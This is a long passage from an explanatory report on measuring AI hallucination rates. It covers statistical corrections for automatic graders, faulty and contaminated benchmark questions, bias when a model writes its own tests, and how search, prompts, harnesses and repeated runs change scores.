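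Correcting an automatic grader's estimate for its errors can be less precise than using human grading alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the tested model's error rate is between 17% and 83%. At an error rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 0.96 for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

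### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the answers under test as on those that people marked. Suppose two systems both have an error rate of 5%, but the second writes vaguer answers, and the grader's specificity on them is 0.90. The grader reports an error rate of 14% for the second system. Correcting this with the first system's specificity of 0.95 gives 10.6%, so the second system wrongly appears to make errors about twice as often as the first.

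Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far larger distortion in real data. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction moved the estimate further from the true difference, which the interval excluded.

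Fiedler explains this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. A grader that guesses at random has a J of 0. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.85 and the one in the legal study has a J of 0.82, so their corrections would be much more stable.

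In biology, estimating the grader's accuracy separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. When J is that low, the organisation needs a better grader or more human marking.

Godbole and Jia tried the same correction on RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six systems. They estimated the grader's accuracy on one system and used it to correct the rates for the other five. This made the estimates worse on three of four kinds of text. For news summaries from one source, the average error grew from 3.9 to 15.3 points. When they used the system with the fewest unsupported statements, the average error on those summaries reached 66 points, because that system produced too few such statements to measure how well the grader caught them.

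Adjusting the cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported" worked better on all four. Many graders return a score, and Godbole and Jia moved the cut-off until the grader's estimate of one system's error rate matched the human estimate. The average error in the estimates for the other systems fell to between 1.9 and 6.0 points. This method makes misses and false alarms cancel out, so the cut-off may stop working for a system with a very different error rate.

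The formula can also give a negative rate. If the specificity is 0.95 and the grader flags 4% of answers, the corrected rate is −1.2%. Chance can cause this, but a clearly negative result suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong for these answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many automatic grades with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In its simplest form,

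estimated error rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the answers that people also marked

For example, suppose a grader flags 9.25% of 10,000 answers as false. People check a random 200 of all 10,000 and find 11 false (5.5%), while the grader flagged 20 of the same 200 (10%). The corrected estimate of the share of false answers is 9.25 + (5.5 − 10), or 4.75%.

PPI can also be seen as a correction to the human rate of 5.5%. The grader flagged a slightly larger share of the 200 answers than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more errors than usual. PPI therefore subtracts the difference, 0.75 percentage points, from the human rate. A refined version, PPI++, first multiplies this difference by a weight. If the grader is poor, the weight is close to zero and the result is close to the human rate. In the example, the best weight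 is about 0.48, so the estimate is 5.5 − 0.48 × 0.75, or about 5.1%.

With a true error rate of 5%, the grader from the worked example, 10,000 automatic grades and 200 human ones, the approximate margins are:

| Method | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.7 |
| PPI | ±3.2 |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 |

PPI++ makes the 200 human grades as informative as about 330 would be on their own. Saving about 130 human grades is useful, but it is less than an organisation might expect from 10,000 automatic grades.

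PPI++ also gave the best results in Fiedler's comparison, with separate human labels for each model. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, it estimated the gap at −0.9 points. In biology, it correctly placed Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, built PPI into a tool for testing RAG systems. ARES estimates how often the retrieved passage is relevant, how often the answer is faithful to the passage, and how often the answer addresses the question. It works in three stages:

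1. A language model writes questions and answers from the organisation's documents. It also produces bad examples, by pairing questions with answers from other passages or by writing answers that contradict the passage.
2. ARES trains a small grader on these examples for each of the three measures.
3. The graders mark the RAG system's output, and PPI corrects the rates using answers that people have marked.

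Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 human labels and found that about 150 was the minimum. The labels have to come from the organisation's own domain.

The ARES paper tested the faithfulness measure on two datasets, using 200 human labels for each. On one, ARES estimated that 47.8% of answers were faithful, against a true figure of 45.8%, although its grader was right on only 62.5% of individual answers. On the other, it estimated 83.5% against 85.9%. Estimates this close can't be expected every time, because an estimate from 200 human labels alone has a margin of error of five to seven points at these rates, and a grader that is right 62.5% of the time can't narrow it much. In a test on working RAG systems, the intervals for the two relevance measures were 6 to 7 points wide on average and contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

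ARES uses one set of human labels for all the systems it compares, which saves a lot of work, but the resulting correction can be wrong for some of them. The average gap between human and automatic grades depends on a system's error rate, even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader in the worked example overstates the error rate by 4.25 percentage points for a system with a true rate of 5%, but by only 2 points for one at 20%. Subtracting 4.25 points from the second system's result would give 17.75% instead of 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it avoids this problem. An organisation using PPI for a deployment decision should have people grade answers from every shortlisted system.

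The trained graders did not transfer to material very different from their training data. A grader trained on English Wikipedia questions did poorly at ranking systems in other languages (Kendall's τ of 0.33) and on computer code (0.28). An organisation with Spanish manuals would need to retrain the graders on Spanish examples.

### What to report

Lee and colleagues want every published score to come with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the test and the human labels. Fiedler gives a longer checklist for reports based on automatic graders. For a factuality test, it amounts to this:

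- Say whether the error rate is raw or corrected, and by which method.
- Treat one model's error rate and the difference between two models as separate estimates, since a comparison is easier to get wrong.
- Give the number of human labels, and say whether they came from each model or from only one.
- Give an interval and say which sources of chance it covers.
- Report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
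- For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models. If its interval excludes zero, a shared correction isn't defensible. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.
- If J is low or differs between the models, make a weaker claim. Don't pick the method with the most favourable result.

Godbole and Jia add that anyone who claims that one system hallucinates less than another should check the grader on answers from both.

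### How many answers to test

Even with a perfect grader, the size of the test limits how precisely it measures the error rate. With 1,000 independent answers and an error rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.4 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

A test that finds no errors in 300 answers is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The usual margin-of-error formula misses this because it gives a margin of zero when there are no errors. The 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so showing that errors occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

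A run with no flagged answers is very unlikely with an imperfect grader. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 would flag about 15 of 300 true answers. When errors are rare, it is more efficient for people to check every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. In the example with 2,000 answers, they would check the 185 flagged answers and perhaps 200 of the others, without knowing which ones the grader had flagged. This would estimate the error rate to within roughly 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points from checking 385 answers chosen at random from the full set.

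These margins assume that the answers are independent, but questions about the same document often aren't. If a system can't read the tables in one manual, it may get every question about those tables wrong. With k questions per document, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for questions on the same document. For 1,000 questions from 100 documents and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.67, and the margin rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The test is then only as informative as about 360 independent questions.

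An organisation doesn't need to know ρ in advance if it uses the bootstrap, as Fiedler does. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the results, with repetition, and measures how much the error rate varies between them. The draws have to match the design of the test, so the organisation should draw whole documents instead of single questions. Using more documents narrows the margin. With two questions from each of 500 documents, the margin in the same example would be only 1.5 points.

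## What goes wrong in the test questions themselves?

Bad questions will give a misleading error rate even with a perfect grader and a large sample. Some reference answers are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. The questions may also be in a model's training data, be much harder than what users ask, or favour the model that wrote them. Some of these defects raise the measured error rate and others lower it, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

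### Wrong, ambiguous and repeated questions

Two teams have checked SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, so its faults are unusually well documented. Wei and colleagues, who built it, had a second person answer every question independently and kept only the questions where the two answers matched. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the grader marked 56 answers wrong. After examining these by hand, the team attributed 15 to grader errors, 13 to the third person's mistakes, and 28 to real faults in the questions. Those 28 are the basis for the published estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

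Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed on the answer, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Others had two correct answers, such as a question asking what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it was there in both 2014 and 2015.

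The true share of flawed questions is probably above 3%, because this check can't find a mistake that all three people made. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so an error there could easily have misled all three.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cleaned the SimpleQA set and cut it to 1,000 questions. They tracked the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The model attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is almost the same as its accuracy.

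| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their sites | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
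| Resolve conflicts between sources (answers that aren't numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicts between sources (numbers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect that many near-duplicates came from the same question writer. Repetition gives a narrow subject too much weight and makes the test look more precise than it is, for the same reason that many questions about one document do. However, removing 38% of the questions as duplicates hardly changed Gemini's score.

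The three duplicate-removal steps also made the test harder. When several questions were alike, the team preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. It applied the same preference when dropping questions to balance topics.

To resolve conflicts between sources, the team removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, and corrected others. That is four times the original estimate of 3%. A stricter standard may explain part of the gap, but the difficulty filter probably explains more, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a hard one, as it did in AA-Omniscience.

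The next step changed which numbers the grader accepts, without removing any questions. The reference answer for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and a reply of 2,111,532 had previously counted as wrong. The new rules require an exact match for counts up to 50 and allow a margin of about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and 5% for numbers above 10,000. This raised the score by 1.9 points. A 5% margin is reasonable for castle visitors but not for a tax threshold, so an organisation should set its own margin for each kind of number.

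### What a stable score hides

Correcting faults in the test raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4, so about a tenth of the model's apparent failures at that stage came from the test itself. The team then removed easy questions to leave developers room to improve, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. That drop offset most of the gain, so the small overall change, from 55.1 to 55.6, understates the effect of the corrections.

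One model's score can't show what happened to the ranking either. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions. The top five kept their order, and only two pairs of neighbours further down swapped places, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.95. The distances between models changed more. The last four changes in this table are statistically significant:

| Model | Original | Cleaned | Change |
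|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 led o4-mini by 2.6 points on the original questions but trailed it by 4.7 on the cleaned ones, so the cleaning would change which of the two someone chose. It would not change the choice of best model, because Google's model led on both versions. Google did the cleaning, but its model's lead over GPT-5 shrank, so the cleaning doesn't appear to have favoured the company.

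### When a few wrong reference answers matter

A correct reply to a question with a wrong reference answer counts as an error. An incorrect reply usually does too, unless it happens to match the wrong reference answer. If w is the share of such questions and e the model's true error rate, then roughly

measured error rate = w + (1 − w) × e

With 3% wrong reference answers, this gives:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Overstated by a factor of |
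|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 7 |

Faulty questions matter little for a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong, but they account for most of the measured errors for a model that gets 2% wrong. They also make good models look more alike than they are. Two models with true error rates of 1% and 2% would have measured rates of 4.0% and 4.9%, so the second would seem to make about a quarter more errors when it really makes twice as many.

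Faulty questions matter more as systems improve, and they matter most for systems that can look things up. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score nearly perfectly on the cleaned questions. When scores are that high, faults in the test could account for many of the remaining errors.

But the faults also become easier to find. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 2%, the grader would mark about 49 answers wrong. An expert could recheck all 49 in a day and would find that about 30 came from faulty questions. The expert should see the model's answer and the reference answer without knowing which is which. This check misses questions where both answers are wrong in the same way, so it's worth rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct too.

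### Answers that go out of date

A reference answer that is right when written can be wrong six months later. If 2% of the facts in a tax guide change every month, about 11% of the answers will be out of date after half a year. The test would then mark down a system that reads the current guide and give credit to a model that remembers the old rules. If the first system's true error rate were 2%, the test would measure about 13%.

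To keep answers from going out of date, SimpleQA allows only questions whose answers won't change. For example, a question about who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season. SimpleQA also bans phrases like "as of 2023" because they made questions sound contrived.

This rule suits a test of general knowledge, but in many domains it would exclude the facts most likely to cause trouble, such as current tax rates, refund periods and supported software versions. Customers who ask about the refund period mean the current one and don't give a date. It is better to store the date with each test item, along with the supporting passage and the document version. When a new version appears, a program can compare it with the old one and withdraw every item whose passage has changed. The question-writing tool then only has to write new questions for the changed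 passages.

Jackson and colleagues estimated a "first answerable date" for the questions in AA-Omniscience, the month when the necessary information became public. A tester can use these dates to report closed-book errors separately for facts newer than the model's training data. If the tester also keeps the old answer alongside the current one, a grader can label a reply as outdated instead of just wrong. Outdated replies are a sign that the system needs current documents, while invented ones may have a different cause.

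New questions also make scores hard to compare over time, as Artificial Analysis warns about the two versions of AA-Omniscience. An organisation that tracks a system from year to year should run both the old and new questions on the same system once, to learn how much of any change in score comes from the questions.

### Contamination

Developers train language models on much of the public web, so public statutes, clinical guidelines and product manuals are probably in the training data. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is for.

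If a model's training data contain the test items themselves, its score no longer represents its knowledge of the rest of the domain. Suppose a model knows 60% of a field's facts and has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions. It will score 72%, and its error rate will appear to be 28% instead of 40%. In a closed-book test, it usually isn't a problem if the training data contain only the underlying facts. A model that learned a drug's approval date from a public document has the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

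With a method like FACTOR, earlier exposure to the exact source sentence is enough to distort the result. The model may assign that sentence a higher probability than the edited variants because the wording is familiar, even if it couldn't state the fact in other words.

Public documents weaken a test of how well a system reads documents, even if no test item has leaked, because the model may answer from memory. The tester can ask the same questions without the documents and set aside those that the model still gets right. Invented documents, as in RIKER, avoid this problem, and so do an organisation's unpublished internal files.

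A common way to look for leaked questions is to publish some, keep the others private and compare the scores. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100. If many models had trained on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

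The timing limits what this comparison can show, though. Artificial Analysis had removed the 600 questions it published with the original version, so the new public questions had probably been public only briefly, if at all. Models that existed at launch could hardly have trained on them. The close match is mainly evidence that the two sets are equally hard. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues had picked the public questions so that models would score about the same on both sets.

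Comparing scores on the public and private questions will become more useful with time. If a model released in 2027 does much better on the public ones, contamination will be the obvious explanation. Testers will have to check models individually, because an average over 86 models can hide large gains by a few. If five models each gained ten points from leaked questions, the average would rise by only 0.6 points.

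An organisation can protect its test by keeping the questions off public websites and checking whether the model's provider may train on what customers send. It can also write a new batch of questions before each major decision and compare the model's error rates on the new and old batches. With 200 questions in each batch and an error rate of 10%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about six points, so the comparison would reveal only a large leak.

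### Selection by difficulty

A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them. A test made up mostly of such questions is saturated, and its builders often replace or remove the easy ones, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Scores then fall even though the models haven't become worse.

Suppose a model answers 4,500 of 6,000 questions correctly, an error rate of 25%. If the builders remove 2,000 questions that all the models get right, this model will have 2,500 of the remaining 4,000 right, and its error rate will rise to 37.5%. If users mostly ask easy questions, the second figure is further from the error rate they will experience, though neither figure matches it.

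Removing questions that all the models get right spreads out their scores without changing their order, since each model loses the same number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis uses a hard version of the physics test CritPt that leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. If one of those models had solved 56 of the 70 problems and another 49, their scores would fall from 80% and 70% to 65% and 47.5%.

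A model outside that group may have failed some of the removed questions, but its score doesn't include those failures. This matters to a deployer because most customers' questions may be easy, and a support assistant that occasionally gets easy questions wrong could still look fine on a test of hard ones.

A filter that keeps only the questions a particular model fails also biases the test against that model. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of 10,000 questions wrong and share half of their mistakes. If the builders keep only the 1,000 questions that A got wrong, A will score zero and B will score 50%, although they are equally accurate. In practice, A would score slightly above zero because its answers vary between attempts.

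Real filters are milder, but the cleaned version of SimpleQA may show the same effect. GPT-4o, one of the three models in the filter, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about four points each, and they may have gaps in their knowledge similar to those of their predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the filter. This explanation is incomplete, because the third filter model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change significantly.

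The questions in the original SimpleQA were filtered using OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's Claude models also scored low, so the questions were hard in general and not just for GPT-4o. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out that the filter put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage of a few points.

An organisation that wants an error rate should keep the easy questions and weight the easy and hard groups by their shares of users' questions. If 90% of users' questions are easy, and the system gets 1% of those and 38% of the hard ones wrong, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 38%, or 4.7%. Testing only the hard questions would give 38%. A separate hard set is still useful for ranking candidate systems, as long as none of those systems was used to select the questions.

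### Tests written by one of the candidates

Language models now write many test questions, and a model may do better on questions it wrote itself. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then had all seven take every test. Because the tests differed in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on a test by the group's average accuracy on that test. They measured a model's self-bias as this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on an established human-written test.

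The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averaged 60% on a test, writing that test would raise a model's own score by about six points in mathematics and three or four in language understanding.

Several models did relatively worse on the generated tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, since the human-written tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, had been public for some time. Contamination distorts individual models' figures but not the average self-bias, because the seven ratios on any test always average 1.

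The team also measured three possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | How the team isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The model writes questions, and another model rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
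| Style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong reference answers are by far the most serious problem. Suppose a model writes a test question about the deadline for an appeal and gives the reference answer as 30 days, when the correct answer is 14. If the same model then takes the test and repeats the mistake, it gets the point, while a model that correctly answers 14 days loses one. The test therefore hides mistakes that the model that wrote it makes consistently.

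*SILENCER* also proposes a remedy of the same name, in which the models share ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on a reference answer. The software then pools the questions, giving more weight to tests whose results agree with the pooled results. In mathematics, this reduced the self-bias from 0.121 to 0.014 (the starting figure differs slightly because the main experiment used varying groups of models). The correlation with results on the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

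Most of that reduction comes from pooling, and much of it is dilution. If three models contribute equally, each writes a third of the test and should keep about a third of its advantage. Self-bias with three writers was 0.031, close to a third of the 0.100 that remained before pooling. Most of the wrong reference answers remain, and the share of correct ones rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, according to the model that checked them. A pooled test is fairer for ranking models, but with about one reference answer in nine wrong, it would be a poor basis for estimating a model's error rate.

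Not every study finds a self-bias. *ProMQA* (2024) had three models write questions about practical procedures and found no sign that a model scored higher on its own questions. The researchers suggest this could be because the models wrote the questions from text alone but answered them with the help of images. Another possible reason is that a person had verified the questions and answers, which would have removed the largest cause that Yuan and colleagues identified.

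It is unclear how large the bias is in tests built from an organisation's documents. In the *SILENCER* experiments, the models wrote questions from a description of the task and supplied the answers from their own knowledge. A model that takes the answer from a document should make fewer mistakes, though it could still misread the same clause twice. GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions from documents and tied for the highest accuracy on them. Without a parallel set of questions written by another model, nobody can tell whether writing the questions gave it an advantage.

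The simplest precaution is to have the questions written by a model that isn't a candidate, preferably one from a different developer. If that isn't possible, an organisation can use several writers and record which one wrote each question. Suppose a candidate gets 6% of its own questions wrong and 11% of the other questions, while the other candidates get about 10% of each set wrong. The candidate's own questions then probably understate its error rate by about five points, and the organisation should leave them out of the comparison for every model.

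## Does a score obtained before release predict errors in use?

A test score predicts errors in use only if the test resembles that use. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. On LongFact, which requires long answers about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family can have hallucination rates as low as about 1% without search. But when Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5-thinking without search on HalluHard, which has harder questions and follow-ups, its hallucination rate averaged 64.8%.

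HalluHard's figures aren't directly comparable with those from SimpleQA and LongFact, because HalluHard also counts true statements with bad citations as errors. Even so, a law firm that had seen only the SimpleQA and LongFact results would have expected far fewer problems than its lawyers would run into.

### How HalluHard imitates real work

HalluHard, published in February 2026, has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One medical question calls for a discussion of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment according to authoritative guidelines. Outside coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. Another language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation contains three answers.

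The grading software then samples five claims from each answer and looks up the cited sources. It can fetch their full text, including PDFs, because search engine excerpts often leave out the relevant passage. One claim failed because the model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, which SimpleQA excludes.

Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. The study tested whole products and distinguished between correct answers and supported ones. Lawyers need answers that are both, because they may copy a tool's citations into a court filing.

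HalluHard's rates cover only statements with a citation, so a model's uncited errors don't count. The software that checks the claims also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The models tested date from late 2025, so the comparisons between settings are more useful now than the rates themselves.

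### Search can change which model is better

Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5, at 53.8% against 60.0%. With search, the order reversed. These are the rates in percent:

| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
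| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 30.2 |

A hospital that tested both models without search and then deployed one with search would probably have picked the wrong model. A software company would have done better with GPT-5.2-thinking, despite its higher average.

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate rose by 2.1 points in law and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points in coding, but both increases could be chance. The margin of error for the difference is about 3.4 points in law, with about 1,500 claims per setting, and about 5 points in coding, with 600 responses. The true margins may be wider because claims from the same conversation aren't fully independent. Search brought GPT-5.2-thinking no clear benefit in law, although it cut the model's error rate in medicine by a third.

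Search eliminated most invented references. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the model's claims still lacked support in the source they cited. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. A test that checked only whether the cited papers exist would therefore have given the two models about the same score.

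Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They also found that GPT cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedias. Claude's lower rate may partly reflect its use of sources that are easier to read. If so, the lower rate would be of little use to a scientist who needs the original paper.

Search can also fail before the model reads anything. The article *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes how Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave six models search tools and asked them about the news. The weakest step was finding the relevant reports. When a deployed system gives a false answer, it helps to record whether the system had found the right document, because a better model may not help if the search failed.

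### How errors carry over between turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A test with only single questions would therefore understate the errors in longer conversations. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. For the research questions, they found that 20% of the wrong references in GPT-5.2's first answers came back later (34 of 166), compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256).

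Most wrong references did not reappear, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also be more specific and call for rarer facts. In coding, the error rate fell from turn to turn because the questions became narrower. Conversations often started with a request to build something and ended with a request to fix one function, which left less room for invention.

An organisation can test whether carried-over errors affect its own system by asking the last question of each test conversation twice, once after the system's real earlier answers and once after versions that an expert has corrected. If the system makes fewer mistakes after the corrected versions, it is building on its own errors, and checking citations before they enter the conversation might help.

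A language model writes the follow-up questions in HalluHard, under instructions to sound natural and engaged. The test doesn't cover how models respond when users misremember facts, change the subject or insist that a correct answer is wrong, as real users do.

### The settings and software around the model

Many models let the deployer choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. A company that tests at the high setting and then switches to a cheaper one can't assume the result still holds. Temperature made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's results, but in the RIKER study it had a large effect on how often models repeated themselves endlessly.

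The system prompt can matter even more. In Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a marketplace for automated services tested whether models invent details missing from a web page, such as a product's current price when the page shows only the old one. Across 16 models, an instruction not to guess cut the share of invented details from 70.7% to 20.2%. The test used only 42 pairs of pages and ran each model once, so it is weak evidence of which model is best, but the effect of the instruction is far too large to be chance. If a developer tests a model with such an instruction and a customer deploys it without one, the developer's figure for invented details will be much too low.

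A score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC-AGI-3 does not test factuality, but a system that searches and reads documents depends on its harness in the same way.

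Developers' own figures can be unstable for similar reasons. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but a copy saved three hours later gave 2%, according to a Fortune story summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026). OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the test software and the run. Variation of that size is a minor problem for a score of 60%, but it is as large as the hallucination rate itself. Over 100,000 answers, the two rates would mean 4,200 and 2,000 hallucinations, without accounting for how the customer's questions differ from OpenAI's.

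### Why a single run can hide an error

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong refund period 10% of the time. A test that asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. If 1,000 customers then ask, about 100 will get the wrong period. Asking ten times would give a 65% chance of detecting the error, and it would take 29 runs to reach 95%.

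This doesn't mean that a single run gives the wrong overall error rate. Across many questions, the errors that a single run misses balance those that it happens to catch. What repeated runs do to the precision depends on the kind of error. With n questions and k runs of each, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( (B + W/k) / n )

where B is how much the chance of an error varies between questions, and W is the average variance from run to run on the same question. Take 1,000 questions and an error rate of 5%. If every question has a 5% chance of going wrong, B is zero, and four runs instead of one halve the margin from 1.4 to 0.7 points. If the model always fails the same 50 questions, W is zero and extra runs add nothing. New questions help in both cases, so they are the better investment for measuring an overall rate. Repeated runs make sense for individual questions where a wrong answer would be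 serious.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can score much lower when they have to be right every time than when they get a single attempt. The team at Google tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

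The gap would probably be a different size for a legal or medical assistant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the exam doesn't focus on factual recall. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, which selects for questions that models answer inconsistently.

Running a test many times in one afternoon can't show how answers change over weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, describes a test that ran for ten weeks. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

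Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or stated the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Clear failures of consistency were rare, though one model abandoned a coherent answer. The report used only 22 questions, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

Answers to the same question can change from day to day by chance, because the provider has updated the model, or because a search returns different pages. An organisation can avoid changes from model updates by using a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one. It should rerun the test whenever the model, the prompt or the search tool changes.

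### Testing with users' own questions

The best test questions are those users ask. FactBench kept only real prompts that models had answered badly, but an organisation with an existing help desk or chatbot can draw a random sample of past questions. It can then remove personal details and run the questions through the complete new system.

The mix of questions affects the score even within one field. On HalluHard, DeepSeek-Chat invented a package, function or command in 49% of its responses about Python and 83% of those about Elixir, a much less common programming language. An average over both would understate the error rate for a company whose programmers write mostly Elixir.

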